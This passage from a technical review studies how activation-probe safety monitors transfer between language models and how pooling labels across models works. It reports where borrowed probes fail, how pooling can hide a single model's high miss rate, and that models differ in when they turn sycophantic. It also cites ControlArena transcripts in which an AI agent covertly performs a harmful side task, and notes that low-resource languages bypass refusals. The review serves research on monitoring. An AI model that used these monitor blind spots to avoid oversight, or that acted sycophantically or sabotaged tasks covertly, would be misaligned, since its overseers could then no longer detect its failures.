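To avoid choosing a layer, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one list before computing the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, that list has 131,072 numbers. When they monitor a response, they compute the 600 angles for each token and average them. Adding a new model requires one pass over the anchors and no labels.

### Fitting a rotation

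Alpman and Altun convert the probe's weights instead of the activations. Both models process the same 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the researchers subtract each model's average activations. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the source's and target's activations for sentence i. The researchers look for the matrix R that minimises

Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − R aᵢ‖²

among matrices that only rotate or reflect, which keeps all lengths and angles the same. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Let A and B contain the two sets of activations, with one sentence per row. If the singular value decomposition of BᵀA, a standard way of factoring a matrix, is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

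A source probe with weights w becomes a target probe with weights Rw. In the shuffled example, R swaps the two activations, so the weights 2 and −1 become −1 and 2. These weights give the copy's activations of 1 and 3 a score of 5, the same as the original. The engineer computes Rw once, and the new probe takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. If the models have different numbers of activations per layer, R preserves lengths and angles only within the part of the space that the 600 sentences cover.

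Alpman and Altun read the activations at the last prompt token, from a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model. Their method therefore assumes that layers at the same relative depth have similar functions.

### Harmful responses from six models

Bakker and Louizos tested their method on two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral-7B, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard classified each model's own responses as safe or unsafe, so the labels are behaviour labels. Depending on the model, 2 to 12 per cent of the responses to BeaverTails and 9 to 11 per cent of the responses to Toxic-chat were unsafe.

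The researchers trained a probe on each model, froze it and applied it to the other five. They also tried choosing one probe for each target without using labels from that target. To do this, they tested the five candidate probes on one another's models and picked the one with the highest average AUROC. The table gives AUROC, followed by recall at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

| Probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
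|---|---|---|
| Own model, ordinary activations | 0.965 / 86% | 0.886 / 69% |
| Own model, anchor angles | 0.949 / 82% | 0.875 / 66% |
| Another model, average of all five | 0.811 / 55% | 0.816 / 48% |
| Another model, chosen source | 0.864 / 64% | 0.836 / 53% |

Converting activations to angles reduced AUROC very little. Moving the probe to another model reduced it more, even with a chosen source model, from 0.949 to 0.864 on BeaverTails and from 0.875 to 0.836 on Toxic-chat. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the transferred probes kept 81 and 90 per cent of the original advantage over chance, respectively.

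The loss looks worse when measured by recall. On BeaverTails, a borrowed probe would miss about 36 per cent of unsafe responses, twice as many as a probe trained on the target model. The BeaverTails figures are rough because each test set had only 200 responses, and only about four of those from the safest model were unsafe.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer, so an ordinary probe for one will run on the other. When Bakker and Louizos tried this, the average AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing. With anchor angles, the Llama probe scored 0.829 on Mistral's BeaverTails responses and 0.895 on its Toxic-chat responses. The Mistral probe scored 0.824 on Llama's Toxic-chat responses but only 0.429 on its BeaverTails responses, so it tended to rank safe responses there as more harmful than unsafe ones.

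Probes trained on Mistral transferred worst on average of the six models, yet probes trained on the other models worked well on Mistral, so a successful transfer in one direction is weak evidence that transfer will work in the other. The average AUROC was 0.849 for transfers within a model family and 0.808 for transfers between families. This gap is smaller than might be expected, so adding a family level to a hierarchical monitor would probably have helped only a little here.

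### Failures of borrowed probes

Bakker and Louizos then applied the chosen probes to three models outside the original group. They also trained a probe on each of these models to find out how much information its activations contained. Each cell gives the AUROC of the chosen probe, then that of the model's own probe.

| Target | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 / 0.951 | 0.876 / 0.896 |
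| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 / 0.856 | 0.726 / 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 / 0.852 | 0.669 / 0.731 |

These models gave so few unsafe answers to BeaverTails (between 1 and 5 per cent) that one of the three OLMo test sets had none. Toxic-chat is a better test because each set of 200 responses has roughly 20 unsafe ones. The borrowed probe did almost as well there as OLMo's own. On Gemma it scored 0.14 lower than Gemma's own, but its score varied widely between runs.

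The clearest failure was in mathematics. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to read the first 128 tokens of a model's solution and predict whether the final answer would be correct. Among the four models in this part of the study, chosen probes trained on other models averaged 0.780 on a new model, about the same as an ordinary probe trained on that model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the probe trained on other models scored 0.524, while one trained on that model's own solutions scored 0.787. The activations contained the information, but in a form that weights learned from other models could not use. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model tested that sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, which the researchers think may have contributed.

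A similar failure occurred with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Given a question and two answers, the probe had to predict which answer was true. Llama-3.2-3B's own probe did well, but probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on Llama-3.2-3B. In the hierarchical classifier's terms, GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics and Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA have large model-specific deviations.

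Across the trivia tests, probes borrowed from other models worked better on models that answered more questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Transfer between Llama models of different sizes followed the same pattern. A probe from the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe, but a probe from the larger model scored only 0.505 on the smaller one. An operator could use a model's accuracy to predict whether a borrowed probe will fail on it, but measuring accuracy requires correct answers, and Bakker and Louizos found no reliable substitute that works without labels. The similarity between two models' anchor distances was only weakly correlated with how well probes transferred between them.

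### Input labels across 30 pairs of models

Alpman and Altun used six models from four families: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, two Gemma 4 models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model can be the source for the other five, which gives 30 pairs. Most of their tests used labels that depend only on the text. The table shows the median AUROC for the first 12 pairs, which involve only the Qwen and Gemma models. The simple probe's weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

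| Label | Simple probe, own model | Simple probe, transferred | Share of advantage over chance kept | Logistic regression, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request is harmful (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Request is unsafe, not just similar to an unsafe one (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| Mathematics problem is hard (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
| Statement is true (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |

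The 18 pairs that involved Llama or OLMo gave similar results, with shares of 99, 97, 94 and 87 per cent. For harmful requests, borrowed probes were almost as good as probes trained on the target. True statements were harder, even though the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the model. This is probably because models have learned different facts, so one model may represent as false a statement that another represents as true. Even when the correct label depends only on the input, then, different models' activations may not be related to it in the same way.

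Logistic regression transferred worse than the simple probe on three of the four tasks. It can improve its fit by using directions in which the activations vary little, and Alpman and Altun found that these directions match poorly between models. Extra data from the source can make the problem worse. When they increased the TruthfulQA training set from 30 to 300 examples and kept the regularisation fixed, the AUROC of a related type of probe rose from 0.83 to 0.89 on the source but fell from 0.72 to 0.62 on other models, because the probe had learned details that were true only of the source.

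More flexible conversions did not help either. Ridge regression and neural networks matched the target model's activations on held-out sentences more closely than the rotation did, but the probes they converted performed worse on all four tasks. These methods reduce average error on ordinary sentences by shrinking directions that matter little in such text but can matter a great deal to a probe.

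Two probes can perform similarly even when their weights are very different. On MATH-500, the cosine similarity between the converted probe and the target's own was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The converted probe still kept about 95 per cent of its advantage over chance, because many different directions can separate the same two classes. An engineer who estimated between-model variance only from the weights could therefore conclude that the models need separate monitors when one set of weights would work nearly as well.

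### Averaging several sources

Alpman and Altun also converted probes from several sources and averaged them, excluding any source from the target's own family. This is a simple way to estimate the shared effect. Averaging raised the median AUROC from 0.967 to 0.976 on XSTest, from 0.808 to 0.821 on TruthfulQA and from 0.771 to 0.781 on MATH-500, closing 38 to 46 per cent of the gap to the target's own probe. On two of the four tasks, the average matched the best single source, which an operator could not have identified without labels from the target.

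Adding a second family of sources raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.011, and adding a third raised it by at most 0.004. The hierarchical model predicts this kind of diminishing return. If each model's weight differs from the shared value with variance τ², then the average of K sources differs from the target's weight with variance

τ²(1 + 1/K).

This is 2τ² for one source, 1.5τ² for two and 1.33τ² for three. It cannot fall below τ² however many sources the engineer adds, because only data from the target can reduce the part due to the target's own deviation.

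### A less favourable test of anchors

When Alpman and Altun compared the two methods on their own four tasks, the anchor method did much worse than Bakker and Louizos's results suggest. Over all 30 pairs, the median AUROC with logistic regression was 0.712 for anchors and 0.820 for the rotation. With the simple probe, the medians were 0.706 and 0.878. The anchor probes worked well on the models they came from, so the loss occurred in the transfer.

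Part of the explanation is that some layers have much larger activations than others, and the pattern differs between architectures. When all the layers are joined into one list, different layers largely determine the angles in different models. Rescaling each layer to the same length raised the median to 0.735, still far below the result with the rotation.

The choice of anchors may also matter. Bakker and Louizos took theirs from the probe's training dataset, whereas Alpman and Altun used general sentences from SQuAD. Alpman and Altun's own rotation improved from 0.88 to 0.90 when they fitted it on unlabelled text from each task's subject area, and the anchor method might have improved too. In Bakker and Louizos's experiments, probes also lost more performance on datasets whose texts were further from the anchors. Alpman and Altun's comparison is good evidence against the anchor method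 with general-purpose anchors, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare if the anchors came from the task itself.

### Sycophancy

Alpman and Altun's sycophancy test addresses the main question about pooling more directly, because models differ in whether they give in to a user's opinion. They used the two Qwen and two Gemma models, which form 12 pairs, with 300 prompts for training and 300 for testing. Each prompt offers two answers and includes the user's opinion.

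On all 300 test prompts, logistic probes averaged 0.82 on their own model and 0.62 after transfer. The simple probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The rotation could have damaged the probes, or the two models could give in on different prompts, in which case even a perfectly converted probe would predict the wrong model's behaviour.

Alpman and Altun separated these explanations by adding an intermediate step. They ran the source's probe on the source's activations but scored its predictions against the target's labels. This step involves no rotation, so any loss must come from differences in behaviour. The further loss when they ran the converted probe on the target's activations comes from the conversion.

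They also repeated the calculation on a smaller set of shared prompts. These appear to be those where the user's opinion contradicts the answer both models would otherwise give, so both could give in to the user.

| Activations | Labels | Simple, shared prompts | Logistic, shared prompts | Simple, all 300 | Logistic, all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.913 | 0.907 | 0.781 | 0.822 |
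| Source | Target | 0.800 | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.695 |
| Target | Target | 0.798 | 0.527 | 0.707 | 0.624 |

Every model serves equally often as source and target, so the average for a target's own probe is the same as the top row. On shared prompts, the simple probe therefore lost 0.115 in total. It lost 0.113 of that before any conversion, so 98.3 per cent of the loss came from the models behaving differently.

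The labels confirm that the models disagreed. On shared prompts, two models had the same label 69.8 per cent of the time. Given how often each model gave in, chance alone would produce about 59 per cent agreement. Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is

(0.698 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.26,

where 1 would be perfect agreement. On all 300 prompts κ was 0.53, probably because that set includes many prompts on which the user agrees with the model and neither model has anything to give in to.

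The simple probe still worked after the conversion, but it continued to predict when the source model would give in. Applied to the target model's activations, it predicted the target's behaviour no better than the source's activations did. The target's activations contained more information, since a probe trained on the target's own labels reached 0.913. Collecting more labels from the source would not close this gap.

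The 98.3 per cent figure applies only to the simple probe on shared prompts. For logistic regression on the same prompts, behavioural differences and conversion damage each caused about half the loss. On all 300 prompts, behavioural differences accounted for 64 per cent of the logistic probe's loss and 31 per cent of the simple probe's, but the estimates for the simple probe are too uncertain to tell which cause was larger. The simple probe's conversion loss is uncertain even on shared prompts, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.045 to 0.043.

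The test is also small. Its prompts cover only 32 claims, so many prompts are variations on the same question, and the four models come from two families. It is good evidence that models can differ in when they are sycophantic, but it gives only a rough idea of how much they differ in general.

Probes for behaviour labels can transfer well between models. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes to predict which option a model was about to choose in a multiple-choice question. With a chosen source model, these probes kept 99 per cent of their advantage over chance on other models. Just before a model answers, its choice is already present in its activations, and models that choose different options can still represent "about to answer B" in a similar way. Predicting sycophancy also requires information about what the model would have answered without the user's opinion. For pooling, the same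 activations, in common coordinates, need to imply the same behaviour. This can be true even when two models give different answers to many prompts.

### Shared mistakes

Studies of model outputs give a broader picture because they can include hundreds of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two leaderboards. On HELM, run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. On the other, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. Among the questions that two models both got wrong, the researchers counted how often the pair chose the same wrong answer.

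When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The formula for κ puts agreement beyond chance at about 0.40 on HELM and 0.34 on Hugging Face, in the same range as for sycophancy.

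Some of this agreement exists because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. That does not weaken the case for pooling, since a monitor that learns from one model's mistake can apply what it learned to every model that makes the same mistake. A more serious limitation is that the measure excludes questions that only one of the two models got wrong, which are the failures pooled data would be most likely to miss. The questions also test knowledge, and models that share misconceptions about history or chemistry may not share a tendency to help with cyber-attacks.

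Kim and colleagues found that similar models make more similar mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. This supports using developer and architecture as covariates in a hierarchical monitor. More accurate models also agreed more often. Their regression for HELM predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions they both miss, compared with 74 per cent for two models one standard deviation above average. If safety failures follow the same pattern, pooling should become more useful as models improve.

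Shared mistakes can also mislead the monitor. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A text guard built from a language model could have similar blind spots, and probes trained on its labels would inherit them for every monitored model.

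### Model-specific style

Other work shows that language models are easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to recognise which model wrote each response. The classifier was highly accurate for many combinations of models. For models trained further after the initial stage, such as chat models, even the first few tokens of a response helped the classifier. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) describes related research in which the model that wrote a text could still be identified after the text was paraphrased or translated.

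These results suggest that a monitor could easily learn to recognise the model that wrote most of its harmful examples instead of the harm itself. Balancing the labels within each source model reduces that risk, and complete pooling allows models to write differently as long as the same text implies the same probability of harm. Strong differences in style are therefore not enough to justify a separate monitor for each model.

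### Which labels vary least between models

Labels for harmful requests have the smallest between-model variance in these experiments. On both of Alpman and Altun's tests of harmful requests, borrowed probes kept about 97 per cent or more of their advantage over chance, so a model-specific deviation has little to correct. An engineer can therefore penalise the deviations heavily or pool completely. Labels that depend on a model's knowledge, such as whether a statement is true, vary more between models, even though the text alone determines the label.

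Labels for a model's own harmful responses fall in between. The harm is visible in the text, but models produce different kinds of harmful response, and transfer for Bakker and Louizos's probes ranged from nearly full on OLMo to much weaker on Gemma. Some weights should be free to vary between models here, and labels from the target model can be used to check whether they need to.

Sycophancy varied most across models. After transfer, logistic probes kept only 39 per cent of their advantage over chance on the full set of prompts, while the simple probe kept 74 per cent. Deception may behave similarly, since whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model that made it represents as true, but that is an inference from the sycophancy results. For labels that depend on the model in this way, pulling a monitor's weights strongly toward the shared weights risks making it predict how some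 other model would behave instead of the one it monitors.

All these comparisons use few models, so they measure the between-model variance only roughly. Alpman and Altun's 30 pairs all come from the same six models. Transfer had looked dependable in the group of models on which Bakker and Louizos developed their probes, but the near-chance result on mathematics came from GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside that group.

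## Does joint training help a model with few labels?

A borrowed probe uses no labels from the target model, and a separate probe uses only those labels. Partial pooling uses labels from both the target model and other models, so it should do better than either probe when target labels are scarce. Few researchers have tested this on language models. The most relevant evidence comes from a system that trains on three models at once and from one small experiment with 4 to 64 target labels.

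### One network with an adapter for each model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues built ACT-ViT to predict from a language model's activations whether the model's answer is wrong. The labels for this task are behaviour labels, since they depend on what the model answered.

1. It takes the activations from every layer at every token of the answer and condenses them into a grid of 8 layers by 100 tokens. Each cell keeps the largest value of each activation in its block, so the grid is the same size for every model.
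2. An adapter multiplies the activations in each cell by a matrix W_m, which converts them to a common length. Each language model m has its own matrix, which is the same for every cell.
3. A shared transformer, of a type that engineers use to classify images, treats the grid as a picture and outputs a score.

ACT-ViT gives each language model its own adapter to convert its activations, then classifies the converted activations with weights that all the models share. Nothing pulls the adapters toward a common value, so ACT-ViT is closer to complete pooling in a learned common format than to the hierarchical classifier, which penalises deviations.

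The researchers used Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five datasets, which gives 15 combinations, each with about 10,000 labelled training answers. They trained one network on all 15 combinations and, for comparison, a separate network of the same design on each. The table shows how much joint training changed AUROC, in points out of 100.

| Dataset | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
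| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | +0.7 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| HotpotQA with supporting documents | +4.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Film roles | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | −0.6 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| TriviaQA | +0.9 | +1.3 | 0.0 |

Joint training was better on 12 combinations, worse on two and equal on one, with an average gain of 1.1 points. The researchers later repeated the joint run with three random seeds, and those runs still averaged 1.0 point above the separate networks.

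This gain can't be credited to pooling models alone, because the joint network also pooled datasets. Half of the total gain came from HotpotQA with documents, and the joint network had also trained on each model's answers to HotpotQA without documents. That may have helped as much as the other models' data did. Training one network per model on all five datasets would have separated the two effects, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues do not report doing so. Every combination of model and dataset also had thousands of labels, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a model with 20 labels would gain.

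The adapters seem to matter. The researchers also tried a simpler network without adapters, which pads shorter lists of activations to a common length. Joint training improved that network on only seven of the 15 combinations and made it worse on eight, with an average gain of 0.2 points. The simpler network differs from ACT-ViT in other ways too, but the result is what one would expect if shared weights need comparable inputs.

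### Adding a new model to ACT-ViT

To test ACT-ViT on a new model, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the shared network on two of the models, froze it, and trained only an adapter for the third. This beat standard probes on 13 of the 15 combinations, and the average gain across all 15 was 2.1 points.

Most of that advantage comes from the network's design. An ACT-ViT trained from scratch on the target combination alone also beats standard probes on most combinations. Reusing the shared network raised the score by only 0.3 points on average over training from scratch, with higher scores in nine comparisons and lower scores in six. The new adapters were also trained on the target's full training sets. If an adapter converts 4,096 activations to 128, the embedding size in the joint runs, it has more than 500,000 weights, far too many to learn from a handful of failures.

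One ACT-ViT result looks much more promising when labels are scarce. The researchers trained ACT-ViT on every combination of model and dataset except Mistral on HotpotQA, then fine-tuned Mistral's adapter on part of the missing training set. With 1,000 labels, ACT-ViT outperformed a standard probe trained on all 10,000. Mistral's adapter had already learned from Mistral's answers on the other four datasets, so the result is evidence that labels for one kind of error can reduce the number needed for another kind in the same model. It does not show that 1,000 labels are enough for a model the network has never seen.

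### More models, same texts

Alpman and Altun ran a cleaner test of pooling across models, though without any target labels. They recorded activations from several families of models on the same labelled texts, rotated them into the target model's coordinates, and trained one logistic probe on all of them. The number of labelled texts stayed the same, so any improvement must come from the additional models' activations on those texts.

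The table gives median AUROC on the target. The last column is for the method described earlier, which averages the simple probes from the different sources.

| Label | Logistic, one source | Logistic, pooled sources | Simple probes, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request is harmful (hh-rlhf) | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Request is unsafe (XSTest) | 0.901 | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| Statement is true (TruthfulQA) | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.821 |
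| Problem is hard (MATH-500) | 0.684 | 0.741 | 0.781 |

Pooling raised the logistic probe's score on all four tasks, by about 0.05 on TruthfulQA and MATH-500. A likely reason is that a direction specific to one source is less useful when the probe has to classify several models' activations. Small differences mean little, because the first column covers all 30 pairs of models and the others cover six targets. Averaging simple probes still worked better on three of the four tasks, which suggests that the type of probe can matter more than pooling the training data.

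### Four to 64 labels from the target

Another experiment by Alpman and Altun comes closest to testing partial pooling directly. For each of six target models, they repeatedly drew 4, 8, 16 or 64 labelled examples and compared three probes.

The target-only probe learned only from the target examples. The researchers trained both a simple probe and a logistic one and reported the better result. The transfer-only probe was the average of simple probes from other model families and used no target labels. The partially pooled probe was a logistic regression with a penalty that pulled its weights toward the transfer-only probe. In the notation of the hierarchical classifier, the shared weights w₀ were fixed in advance, and the target examples determined only the deviation from them. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation on the same examples.

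| Task | Probe | 4 labels | 8 labels | 16 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Target only | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| | Transfer only | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| | Partially pooled | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| XSTest | Target only | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| | Transfer only | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| | Partially pooled | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.968 |
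| TruthfulQA | Target only | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.817 | 0.881 |
| | Transfer only | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| | Partially pooled | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.880 |
| MATH-500 | Target only | 0.615 | 0.673 | 0.724 | 0.780 |
| | Transfer only | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| | Partially pooled | 0.751 | 0.759 | 0.764 | 0.793 |

With four labels, partial pooling beat the target-only probe on all four tasks, by 0.012 to 0.136. But on three of those tasks, the transfer-only probe, which doesn't use the four labels, beat partial pooling.

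Alpman and Altun decided in advance that the partially pooled probe would succeed if, with 16 labels or fewer, it beat both alternatives by at least 0.01 on at least three tasks. It reached that margin only on TruthfulQA, with 16 labels, so they make no general claim for the method.

That standard was almost impossible to meet on hh-rlhf and XSTest, because the transfer-only probe was already about as good as a simple probe trained on all the available labels, which left little room for a gain of 0.01. On MATH-500, the partially pooled probe beat both alternatives by more than 0.01, but only with 64 labels, which was over the limit.

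The MATH-500 results also point to a weakness in how the researchers set the penalty. A strong enough penalty would have kept the partially pooled probe at the transfer-only score of 0.781, but the probe scored 0.751 with four labels. Cross-validation must often have chosen too weak a penalty, which is unsurprising with so few examples. An operator with several well-tested models could instead choose the penalty by treating each of them in turn as the new model, which Alpman and Altun did not try.

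On XSTest, extra labels made the partially pooled probe worse. With 64 labels it scored 0.968, below both the transfer-only and target-only probes. The training prompts for this task came from JailbreakBench, so a probe can learn details that help on JailbreakBench but hurt on XSTest. Ordinary logistic probes had the same problem. When Alpman and Altun increased their training set from 50 to 200 examples, cross-validation chose weaker penalties and AUROC on XSTest fell from 0.979 to 0.958. The partially pooled probe probably got worse for the same reason.

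Partial pooling looks better as protection against a bad choice of probe. Over the 16 combinations of task and label count, the partially pooled probe was never more than 0.030 below the best of the three, while the transfer-only probe fell as much as 0.059 below and the target-only probe as much as 0.166. That is useful to an operator who can't tell in advance whether the target has enough labels.

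All four tasks use input labels, the kind for which operators need the method least. Sycophancy, where the models differed most, would have been a more informative test, but this experiment did not include it.

### Borrowing from a related kind of harm

Text guards are a parallel case, where the data is grouped by kind of harm instead of by monitored model. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 language models to answer a classification question with a single token, 1 or 0. Their main target task used ControlArena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent completes a coding task and sometimes also does a harmful side task that nobody requested.

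A guard trained only on conversations about cyber-attacks achieved 75 per cent of the improvement that came from training on ControlArena itself. A guard trained on film reviews, as an unrelated comparison, did surprisingly well on a separate test of hidden reasoning. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model's very poor calibration on that test. Some of the benefit of training on data from other sources may therefore have nothing to do with harm.

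Martin and Roger then kept the ControlArena training data fixed and added increasing amounts of cyber-attack data, with a prompt that specified which question the guard should answer. Performance on ControlArena was still improving when cyber-attack examples outnumbered ControlArena examples 14 to 1. This is encouraging for an organisation whose labels come mostly from a few models, because the larger dataset did not make the guard worse on the smaller one.

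Pooling can weaken what a model learns from the smaller dataset when the imbalance is large. Martin and Roger mixed 3,000 classification examples with 200,000 examples of general instruction following. Each classification example contributed one token to the training loss, while each instruction example contributed about 4,000, and the mixture lost much of the benefit of classification training. Training on the classification examples first preserved most of that benefit, as did multiplying their loss by 125. An engineer who pools data therefore has to check each model's share of the loss as well as its number of examples.

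The researchers found two ways in which the guard applied a rule learned from its training data instead of following its prompt. In the first, which they call overflowing, a guard trained to flag cyber-attacks also began flagging chemical harms and misinformation, although it was prompted to flag only cyber-attacks. In the second, called sticking, they gave the trained guard a conversation about cyber-attacks and asked whether the user was French. It tended to say yes because the conversation was harmful. Before this training, the model had answered such questions correctly. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both problems and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

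Sticking could also undermine a simple form of partial pooling. An operator might train one guard on data from all the monitored models and use the prompt to describe how each model differs, for example that a certain coding agent rarely runs its tests. If the agent's messages look like the training data, the guard may apply the common rule despite the description. Martin and Roger did not test this, and most of their experiments used a single family of language models, so it remains a risk to check for.

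### Languages with few examples

Languages provide another parallel. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studies why language models often answer harmful requests in languages such as Swahili and Khmer that they would refuse in English. The study used three models and 23 languages. It computed a shared harm direction from ten widely used languages, in the same way one computes the weights of a simple probe.

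The shared direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the six languages with the least online text, but harmful prompts scored lower there than in widely used languages. A threshold set on the widely used languages could therefore miss many of them.

Aziz and colleagues used the same few labelled prompts from the target language in two ways, to choose a new threshold for the shared direction and to estimate a new direction. With few labels, keeping the shared direction usually gave the higher F1, and one or two examples of each class were often enough to improve on the original threshold. The new directions improved with more labels. These results support adjusting the intercept or threshold before the weights when labels are very scarce.

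They then used a classifier to make the models refuse more selectively. It scores each prompt on ten shared directions, so training estimates only ten weights and an intercept. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the system adds the shared direction to the model's activations, which makes a refusal more likely, and it removes that direction when the label is harmless. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused, averaged over the six languages.

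| Model | No intervention | Shared data only | Shared data plus 32 target examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Shared data provided most of the benefit for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama, a classifier trained only on shared data was worse than no intervention, but adding 64 target examples made it much better than no intervention. An operator who had tested the method only on Qwen and Gemma would have had no warning that shared data alone could fail on Llama.

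Labels from one of the six languages could sometimes replace labels from another. For Gemma, the average F1 was 0.91 whether the extra labels came from the test language or a different one. For Llama, it was 0.80 with labels from the test language and 0.63 with labels from another.

The parallel with monitored models is limited because the dataset's prompts are mostly machine translations of the same English texts. Their content therefore varies much less between languages than failures would between AI models. The labels also describe the prompts, so the study does not address differences in behaviour.

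### When joint training does harm

On XSTest with 64 labels, the partially pooled probe did worse than the probe trained on the target's data alone, which is an example of negative transfer.

The earlier formula for the expected squared error of a miss-rate estimate shows when this happens. For one particular model, δ² takes the place of the between-model variance τ², where δ is the difference between that model's true miss rate and the average. With s² for the sampling variance σ²/n and w for the weight on the model's own data, the error is

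w²s² + (1 − w)²δ².

Without pooling the error is s², so complete pooling does harm when δ² > s². Substituting the partial-pooling weight, τ²/(τ² + s²), shows that partial pooling does harm when

δ² > 2τ² + s².

In the earlier example, true miss rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. With 20 tests, s is 6.7 points. Complete pooling then gives a worse estimate than the model's own data if the model is more than 6.7 points from the average, and partial pooling does if it is more than 8.8 points away. If the true rates follow a normal distribution, complete pooling is worse for about 9 per cent of models and partial pooling for about 3 per cent. With 1,000 tests, these shares rise to 81 and 15 per cent, although partial pooling then hardly changes the estimate, so it usually does little harm.

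Negative transfer is therefore uncommon for a rarely probed model, but it can be severe when it does occur, because the error from shrinkage grows in proportion to δ. One remedy is to penalise the size of the deviation instead of its square. If y is the observed miss rate, the estimate is the θ that minimises

(y − θ)²/(2s²) + |θ − μ|/s.

This moves the observed rate toward the average by at most one standard error, even for an unusual model. A model with 8 misses in 20 has an observed rate of 40 per cent and a standard error of about 11 points, so its estimate is 29 per cent, compared with 18 per cent under ordinary partial pooling.

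Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, study the same problem for whole sets of parameters. They point out that the similarity between tasks is usually unknown. Their methods give each task its own parameters and use a penalty to pull these toward a common structure. They prove that the methods adapt to how similar the tasks are and remain reliable when some tasks are outliers.

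These guarantees may not apply directly to activation probes. According to *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026), Duan and Wang's analysis requires well-conditioned inputs, which roughly means that the inputs vary substantially in every direction. Activations do not vary this way. Alpman and Altun examined 20,000 ordinary sentences and found that a quarter of the directions accounted for 97 per cent of the variance. The 2026 paper replaces the standard penalty with one that does not need this condition. For linear regression, it proves that when the other tasks do not help, the error stays on the order of d/n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of labels for the task. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is the same rate as training separately.

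Matching the performance of separate training helps little when an operator has very few labels. With 4,096 weights and 20 labels, d/n is about 205, so the guarantee allows a very large error. With the ten shared directions and 64 target examples that Aziz and colleagues use, d/n is about 0.16.

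## When pooling hides one model's failure

The Beta(5.5, 49.5) prior again describes a group of well-tested models whose miss rates average 10 per cent. When the monitor misses 8 of 20 harmful responses from a new, rarely probed model, partial pooling lowers that model's estimated miss rate from 40 per cent to 18 per cent. If the monitor keeps missing 40 per cent of the model's harmful responses, the estimate reaches 25 per cent after 55 tests in total and 36 per cent after 400, when the monitor has missed 160. An operator who acts only when an estimate reaches 25 per cent would have to find 35 more harmful responses before acting.

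Yet the first 20 results already contain a warning. If the new model belonged to the group, the probability of m misses in n tests would be

P(m) = C(n, m) · B(5.5 + m, 49.5 + n − m) / B(5.5, 49.5),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m tests out of n and B is the beta function. Adding the probabilities for 8 to 20 misses gives 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. The pooling formula makes no use of this figure. It gives the model's own data a weight of 20/75 whatever the results, so it discounts a very surprising result as heavily as an ordinary one.

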